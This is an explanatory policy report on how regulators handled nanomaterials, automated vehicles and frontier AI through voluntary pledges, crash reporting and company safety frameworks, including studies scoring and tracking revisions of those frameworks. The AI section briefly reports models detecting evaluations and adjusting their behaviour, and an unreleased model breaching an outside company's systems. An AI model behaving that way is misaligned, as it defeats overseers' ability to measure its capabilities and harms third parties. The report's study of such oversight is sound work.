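The European Union instead revised its chemicals law, REACH. A working group on nanomaterials was due to finish its advice on the law in 2012, but the nano-specific requirements did not apply until January 1, 2020. Since then, a company registering a substance has had to describe each nanoform, or each set of similar nanoforms, by particle size, shape, surface area and surface treatment, and show that its safety data are relevant to those forms. Chemical identity alone no longer makes two materials equivalent, which directly addresses the problem that Frater and colleagues found in 2006. But registration still starts at one tonne a year, a threshold whose limitations the UK Government had acknowledged in 2009. The threshold for France's register is ten thousand times lower.

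Ten EU member states, together with Croatia, asked the European Commission in 2012 for a Europe-wide reporting scheme. The Commission considered a register but chose an observatory, which the European Chemicals Agency opened in 2017. The observatory is a public website that combines information from REACH registrations, national registers, cosmetics notifications and research. It costs companies much less than a register and is easier for the public to use than the separate sources. But it cannot require companies to supply information, so products that fall outside other reporting rules may not appear in it.

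### Building the test methods

Meanwhile, two international bodies worked on the measurement gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry, formed a nanotechnology committee in 2005 to agree on terms, measuring methods and reference materials. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006. OECD members accept safety data from one another if laboratories follow the organisation's test guidelines, so a company can run a test once and use the result in many countries.

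The working party began with 14 nanomaterials that were on the market or close to it, including carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide. Countries volunteered to sponsor the testing of particular materials, with Britain, for example, leading on cerium oxide and zinc oxide. The UK Government put the cost of the program at £30–40 million. The researchers had to study the materials while also finding out which tests worked on them, since a surprising result might come from the particle or from the way the laboratory had prepared it.

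In 2013 the OECD concluded that its existing approach to testing chemicals was generally suitable for nanomaterials, but that some methods needed adapting. An inhalation study on rats, for instance, still makes sense if researchers measure the particles reaching the animals and what remains in their lungs. The detailed revisions took much longer. The OECD adopted a guideline on how nanoparticles disperse in water in 2017 and revised its inhalation guidelines at about the same time. It did not adopt a guideline for measuring the size of nanoparticles until 2022, although size defines a nanomaterial.

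That was 16 years after the working party began. To write such a guideline, experts must choose a method, test whether several laboratories get matching results with it, and win the approval of member governments. Particles of different shapes and materials may need different instruments. In the mid-2020s the set of guidelines was still incomplete, and work continued on methods for measuring how fast particles dissolve and where they go in the body. The EU's nano-specific requirements therefore took effect before all the agreed methods were ready. Technical standards for its AI law have also run late.

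### Did the voluntary schemes cost years?

The timeline gives the critics some support. The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary program in June 2005 and did not finish the program until the beginning of 2010. According to Denison, a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the agency in 2005 to limit basic reporting to six months and to prepare compulsory rules at the same time. The agency instead ran an open-ended program and prepared no such rules. When the program opened, the British scheme had received nine submissions in 16 months, so the EPA had good reason to expect a weak response.

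Each year of delay also left fewer uses for the EPA to control through the first of the three rules planned for 2010. That rule would have covered only significant new uses of a chemical, and people in the field told GAO that nanomaterials were entering the market so rapidly that many uses were no longer new.

But the voluntary program can't explain most of the wait for the 2017 rule, because seven of the roughly eleven and a half years between the first meeting and the final rule came after the program ended. As a rough comparison, France took about four years to go from a proposal to its first declarations, so the EPA would have needed some time even if it had started drafting in 2005. The law also made some rules hard to write. To order tests, the agency had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that significant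 exposure or release was likely. Either finding was difficult for a little-studied material made in small amounts.

The program taught the EPA less about what to ask in a compulsory rule than its defenders suggest, because the agency knew most of the questions before the program began. It had based the voluntary form on the notice that companies already had to file for new chemicals, adding properties relevant to nanomaterials, and the reporting rule it planned in 2010 asked for much the same information. Some of what the EPA learned was still useful. It wrote that the submissions had informed its thinking about how to structure reporting and any future requirements, and it planned to use them to work out which uses of nanomaterials already existed. It had also learned from other countries that such schemes needed deadlines, outreach and protection for trade secrets.

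The EPA learned from the voluntary program mainly that few companies would respond and that few had safety studies to send. The agency did better where the law already required notice. Between 2005 and 2010 it received more than 90 notices for nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, and it could respond by limiting their use or ordering tests. The voluntary program probably delayed regulation in the United States by a few years. The EPA could have avoided most of that delay by drafting a rule while it collected voluntary reports, as its advisers proposed in 2005.

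An earlier rule would still have left the main scientific question open. The government could have used it to learn who was making which nanomaterials, and in what quantities, because companies had this information and were not reporting it. But the rule could not have produced toxicity studies that nobody had done, or made results comparable before scientists agreed on how to measure the particles.

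## Automated vehicles: from voluntary safety reports to compulsory crash reports

Regulators of automated vehicles, unlike those of nanomaterials, knew what to count, because police and hospitals already record crashes, injuries and deaths. But deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet can drive for years without showing whether it is safer than human drivers. The US government first invited developers to describe their safety work, then in 2021 ordered them to report crashes. At the end of 2026 it still had no agreed test of how well a vehicle drives itself.

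### Standards written for a human driver

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency does not approve them before sale. By law each standard must "be stated in objective terms", so it usually sets a measurement and a pass mark. None of the standards tests driving, because NHTSA wrote them for vehicles with human drivers, whom the states examine and license. A company could therefore sell a self-driving car that had the required equipment without any federal test of how the car drove.

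Equipment is also much easier to test. As Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, engineers can define the conditions in which a curtain air bag must work and recreate them in a laboratory. Traffic is too varied for that, so developers tested on public roads, usually with a trained person ready to take over.

Some standards were an obstacle to driverless vehicles. In June 2026 NHTSA moved to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). Until such changes take effect, companies generally need an exemption to deploy vehicles without the required equipment. Bode (2026) reports that in September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla over the Cybercab taxis it had deployed in Austin, Texas, without going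 through the exemption process.

### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fleet that has done so, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

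(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A true rate above 3/*n* is still possible, but it would have produced at least one fatal crash more than 95% of the time.

In 2013 the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a fleet's death rate after *n* miles without a death is 3/*n*, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, which gave an upper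 bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. That was too few miles to show whether the cars were very safe or very dangerous.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the same bound requires about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 vehicles. Evidence about injuries comes sooner because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

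All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. If an update alters how a car reacts to pedestrians, earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by road testing before release. They recommended simulations, scenario tests and pilot programs, together with rules designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

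### The voluntary self-assessments

NHTSA first asked developers to describe how they addressed safety. In September 2017 it published guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, inviting them to issue voluntary safety self-assessments on 12 topics, including the conditions a system was designed for, how it detected and responded to objects, what it did when something failed, and how the company had validated it and protected it from hackers. A 2016 version had listed 15 topics, but the agency dropped privacy, ethics and registration. NHTSA said companies did not have to publish an assessment or wait for its approval before testing or selling a vehicle.

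Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, published the first voluntary safety report in October 2017. By late 2019 only 16 developers had published one, although dozens of companies were testing vehicles. The agency's list later passed 20. In its guidance, the agency did not ask for mileage, crash counts or test results and set no pass mark, so a company could explain how it tested its system without revealing how well the system had performed. The guidance also excluded Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must keep watching the road. Far more cars had Level 2 systems than had automated driving, which covers Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5.

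In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber did not publish a self-assessment until eight months after the crash, and even an earlier one could easily have omitted this flaw if it described only in general terms how the car detected objects. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads, but NHTSA left them voluntary.

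### The standing general order

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. It did not need a new law, because the existing vehicle safety statute lets it order any person to file reports. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA's sources of prompt crash notices had previously been limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) describes the order's aims as greater transparency and safer new technology. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names and serves, including makers of Level 2 systems.

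A company can comply with crash-reporting rules without any agreed test of safe driving. It must report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the system switched off just before impact. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including an unverified news story or lawsuit. A crash can count even if the vehicle hit nothing, as long as someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed. California's SB 53 now also requires frontier AI developers to report incidents.

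NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The original gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update after ten. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days | Five days |
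| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage, generally above $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |

Damage below $1,000 still makes a crash reportable if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations.

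Some observers had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the 2025 version kept the basic structure but significantly eased some of the reporting. That version runs for three years, until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes NHTSA's plan to make the reporting requirements permanent through a formal rule. In May 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it would continue to collect reports under the order.

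### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders need these items to understand what went wrong. Tesla has often redacted its narratives. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more deaths in the federal filings and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Autopilot and FSD (Full Self-Driving) are different Tesla products, so withholding the version can hide which one was in use.

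Even complete records would not show which company is safest, because the order does not collect mileage. A fleet with 5 crashes in 1 million miles would have fewer crashes than a fleet with 20 in 10 million, but 2.5 times the crash rate. The reports also include crashes that another driver caused. Some companies drive mainly on highways and others in crowded city centers, where minor collisions are more common.

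Better crash records can make a company look less safe. When NHTSA released its first data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, and Honda for 90. Tesla had many cars with such systems, and they automatically sent the company crash data. Manufacturers with less connected cars often had to wait for a customer or a lawyer to tell them about a crash. NHTSA also warns that, in the older data, companies sometimes misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

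The reports are more useful for finding individual crashes that should be investigated. NHTSA can open an investigation as soon as it sees a worrying case and then press for a recall, without first calculating a crash rate.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

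Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before company representatives met regulators the day after the crash. The representatives played or tried to play a video in those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

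California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to give the agency extra information about its fleet for at least two years. That November the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that deferred prosecution. California's utilities regulator had already imposed a $112,500 penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

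Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions, and losing its permits hurt it far more. A developer could have left the same facts out of a voluntary self-assessment without breaking any law, but the order required crash reports, so NHTSA and prosecutors could punish Cruise for a specific false statement. The order also gave other companies a reason to be thorough.

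Even with the order in place, regulators needed the video to see that the written account was incomplete. A crash count would not have helped either, since it would have included just one collision, which a human driver had started. The place to report that the taxi moved again was the narrative, which is one of the three items that companies may ask to keep confidential.

### Crash rates after launch

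Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which lets researchers calculate its crash rates. Its own researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. These studies are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles injured fewer people than human drivers did in the places where they operated, although Waymo took part in both.

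The evidence on deaths was much weaker. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would give an upper bound on the death rate of about 5.3 per 100 million miles, roughly five times the human rate of 1.09. Deciding which deaths to count is also difficult. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco struck several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so a consistent comparison has to include this one.

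Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than three years, compared with the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock calculated for 100 cars. But a company can drive that far only after launching a large commercial service, so the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

The crash rate for human drivers is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, while an automated car's sensors record almost every minor collision. Researchers therefore have to adjust the human figures upward, and the comparison for minor crashes depends heavily on how they do it.

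Crash rates also miss dangerous or disruptive behavior that does not end in a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA complained of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. They had also driven through construction zones at speed, which led the company to recall thousands of vehicles and suspend its freeway service, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports.

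### Safety cases in place of a fixed test

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on certain streets at up to 45 miles per hour. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the car yields to pedestrians at night, and supports each with simulations, track tests and road data. The developer must also explain why this evidence is representative of those streets. A reviewer can then challenge any step. Because the argument doesn't depend on a single test, the method suits a technology that has no agreed safety test.

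A developer writing a safety case may start from the conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors and officials had completed a safety case for it. The official review found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A safety case is much more useful if a competent outsider has the time, access and authority to reject it.

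Two bills in Congress would have required safety cases for automated vehicles. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on February 5, would forbid companies to sell an automated vehicle without one. The safety case would have to cover the vehicle's hardware and software, its intended operating conditions, the company's hazard analysis, and its cybersecurity plan. Much of this was already in the voluntary 2017 guidance. Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and show them to NHTSA only on request.

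Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that vehicle standards must by law be objective, but the bill would require a car to respond "appropriately" to pedestrians and give a human driver "sufficient" time to take over. A manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about what either word means, and the bill does not require NHTSA to set measurable limits.

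The bill would also end the standing order for automated vehicles and replace it with a national crash database. Companies would have to report a crash within 30 days of it happening or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. They would have to report their mileage every quarter for five years. NHTSA would learn of individual crashes later, but it could finally calculate crash rates for every company.

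Under the bill, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle that had a safety case, or require their own reports of the same crashes. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) called this a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". The objection is strong as long as no federal official has to review a safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. A subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11, according to Congress Docket. Congress had failed to enact earlier versions in 2017 and 2021.

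The second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a highway funding package with rules for automated trucks. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports approval by a House committee, not the full House, by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, 2026. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard under which manufacturers would use a safety case to show that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. RAND's calculation also applies to that comparison for deaths, so manufacturers would have to rely largely on indirect evidence. An advocate for small trucking operators objected to self-certification, telling Marquette (2026), in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*, "We don't really trust the AV manufacturers".

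The full House had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that safety and transit groups urged Democrats to abandon the bill after the party won the midterm elections, but that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not start from scratch.

Meanwhile, NHTSA has begun to develop the tests it lacks. In the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, it proposes to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated driving and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. In July 2026 the agency was still preparing to ask the public and industry for comments. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than eleven years after it first invited self-assessments.

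Other countries are combining safety cases with government approval. Since 2021 a UN regulation has allowed cars to drive themselves in a motorway lane with a person ready to take over, at first only up to 60 kilometers per hour and since 2023 up to 130. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving and sent it to the full vehicle forum for a vote planned for June. Such regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and reporting once vehicles are on the road. In countries that apply it through their usual approval system, an authority would have to approve the vehicle before it went on sale. The United States does not belong to that system,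 and under both of the bills in Congress manufacturers would continue to certify their own vehicles.

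## AI companies' pledges and safety frameworks since 2023

NHTSA could order car companies to report crashes, but there was no similar count of the severe harms people feared from general-purpose AI, such as help with building a biological weapon, because nobody had seen them happen. In 2023 and 2024 governments instead asked AI companies for promises, and many companies wrote their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Researchers have since examined whether the companies kept their promises, how much the rules commit them to, and how the rules have changed.

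### The promises made in Washington and Seoul

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet, which lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and to help outsiders report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities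 and limitations, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments did not specify any test that a model had to pass or any result that would stop a release. Some called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Their scope was also unclear. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful" than any already released, and the September version compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one, but neither defined overall power. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

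The next, more specific promises came on May 21, 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined by February 2025.

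AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below these thresholds.

Each company chose its own thresholds and could define them by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people used the model. The text required that it be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but gave no method. Governments had no shared thresholds either, though the UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 nations had agreed to start developing some. The companies could also change their approach as the science developed,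 provided they published their reasons.

### From a capability to a safeguard

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have a certain protection in place before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. For cybersecurity, the process works like this:

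1. OpenAI names the capability that worries it, which is finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. It sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
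3. Staff evaluate the model and compile the results in a capabilities report.
4. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company.
5. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership takes the decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can reverse it.

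Every step after the third depends on the evaluation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, so a reassuring result does not prove that a model is below the threshold.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

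The threshold was one reason OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools, and said it would revise the framework. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, which the framework allows if the company judges its safeguards sufficient.

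### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and wrote criteria for each. For example, a company got the point for "empowering trust and safety teams" if it publicly identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

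OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the researchers' cutoff date, scored lowest at 13.3%. The average was about 53%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap may reflect how well the commitments fitted each business, since a few signatories mostly do not develop their own models.

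The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points while its score sheet gives Palantir all three. The next-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, or that they shared non-public information with the government.

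These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the companies had promised publication in only one of the eight commitments. A company could score zero because it had done nothing or because it had kept its work private. Companies have some reason to keep security measures secret, but at least one had disclosed something about each of the three measures for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have said more.

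High scores need the same caution. The score for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such commitments publish a report after six months explaining what they did about each one.

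### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework. The graders, who worked at the risk management organization SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They deducted marks for phrases such as "may consider" where a framework could have made a firm commitment.

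Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The graders calculated that a framework combining the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

Copying would help much more with governance than with analyzing and evaluating risk. The combined framework scored 75% on governance, which includes risk committees and audits, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. AI companies can borrow the idea of a risk committee from banks, but nobody has developed a method for measuring catastrophic AI risk. The lack of such a method explains some of the low scores, but not why only one of the twelve companies had a dedicated management committee for risk.

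Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already identified. The median score for protections against people losing control of an AI system was 6%, and companies mostly offered research plans.

SaferAI graded the frameworks against a demanding standard taken from an earlier proposal by its own researchers. It had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them almost equal scores.

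A company may also fail to follow its own framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Grades of frameworks also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had graded.

### Changes that companies did not announce

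Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments during the study without clearly explaining why. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how common this was. He collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that he could retrieve and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. He traced 710 commitments and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, as when "will" becomes "may". He then checked whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

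For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of the revision. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts clearly identified 140 (36%). They mentioned another 134 only in general terms, for instance by naming the topic without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and left out the remaining 118 (30%). The study counts both the vague mentions and the omissions as "silent", which gives its headline figure of 64%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

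Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass and later repeated it three times, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement with Zhu's codes was at least 0.92 on whether a commitment had changed materially and in which direction. It was about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or vague.

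Re-checking the coding also lowered the figure for complete omissions from 53% to 30%, while the combined figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The combined figure is therefore safer to rely on, although human coders would be better, especially since Anthropic's models coded Anthropic's own documents as well as its competitors'.

Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure counts changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without those changes, it is 70%. It also leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, there would be roughly as many strengthenings as weakenings, though a new promise to report may not make up for a lost promise to stop training.

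OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework weakened 30 existing commitments and strengthened 2, and Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 and strengthened 4. Meta's 2026 revision and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened slightly more commitments than they weakened. Commitments about internal governance changed most often. Companies left 78% of those changes unclear or unmentioned, compared with 46% of changes to which risks they would evaluate.

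Zhu gives the old and new wording of many commitments, including these:

| Company and years | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures cannot keep up | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No mention |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | No mention |
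| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | A threshold of AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial speed-up from historical rates | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Said it had adjusted the timing to match regulation |
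| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Stated the change |
| xAI, 2025 to 2026 | Keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50% on a named test | Apply general criteria for acceptable risk | None published |

Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. They omitted the two kinds of change entirely at similar rates, 33% and 30%, so the gap came mostly from describing weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide them. The people who write summaries of changes may simply be more interested in what they have added.

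A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so it cannot omit a change. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, but it did not publish one for version 3.0 of its safety framework, its largest revision. Its written account of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 material changes unclear or unmentioned, including the move of its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. Anthropic has since removed three earlier versions of that document from its website, so readers cannot check its list of changes. Meta went further in 2025 and replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, while the old text had also covered models that matched them.

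Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since the people revising a framework already have both texts.

### Who may rewrite a promise

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They set the first thresholds with little experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and some were bound to be wrong. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will update the framework as it learns more. The recombinant DNA guidelines, which at first had no revision procedure, show the drawbacks of rules that are hard to change. Revision can also make rules stricter, as OpenAI said it intended after the events of August 2026.

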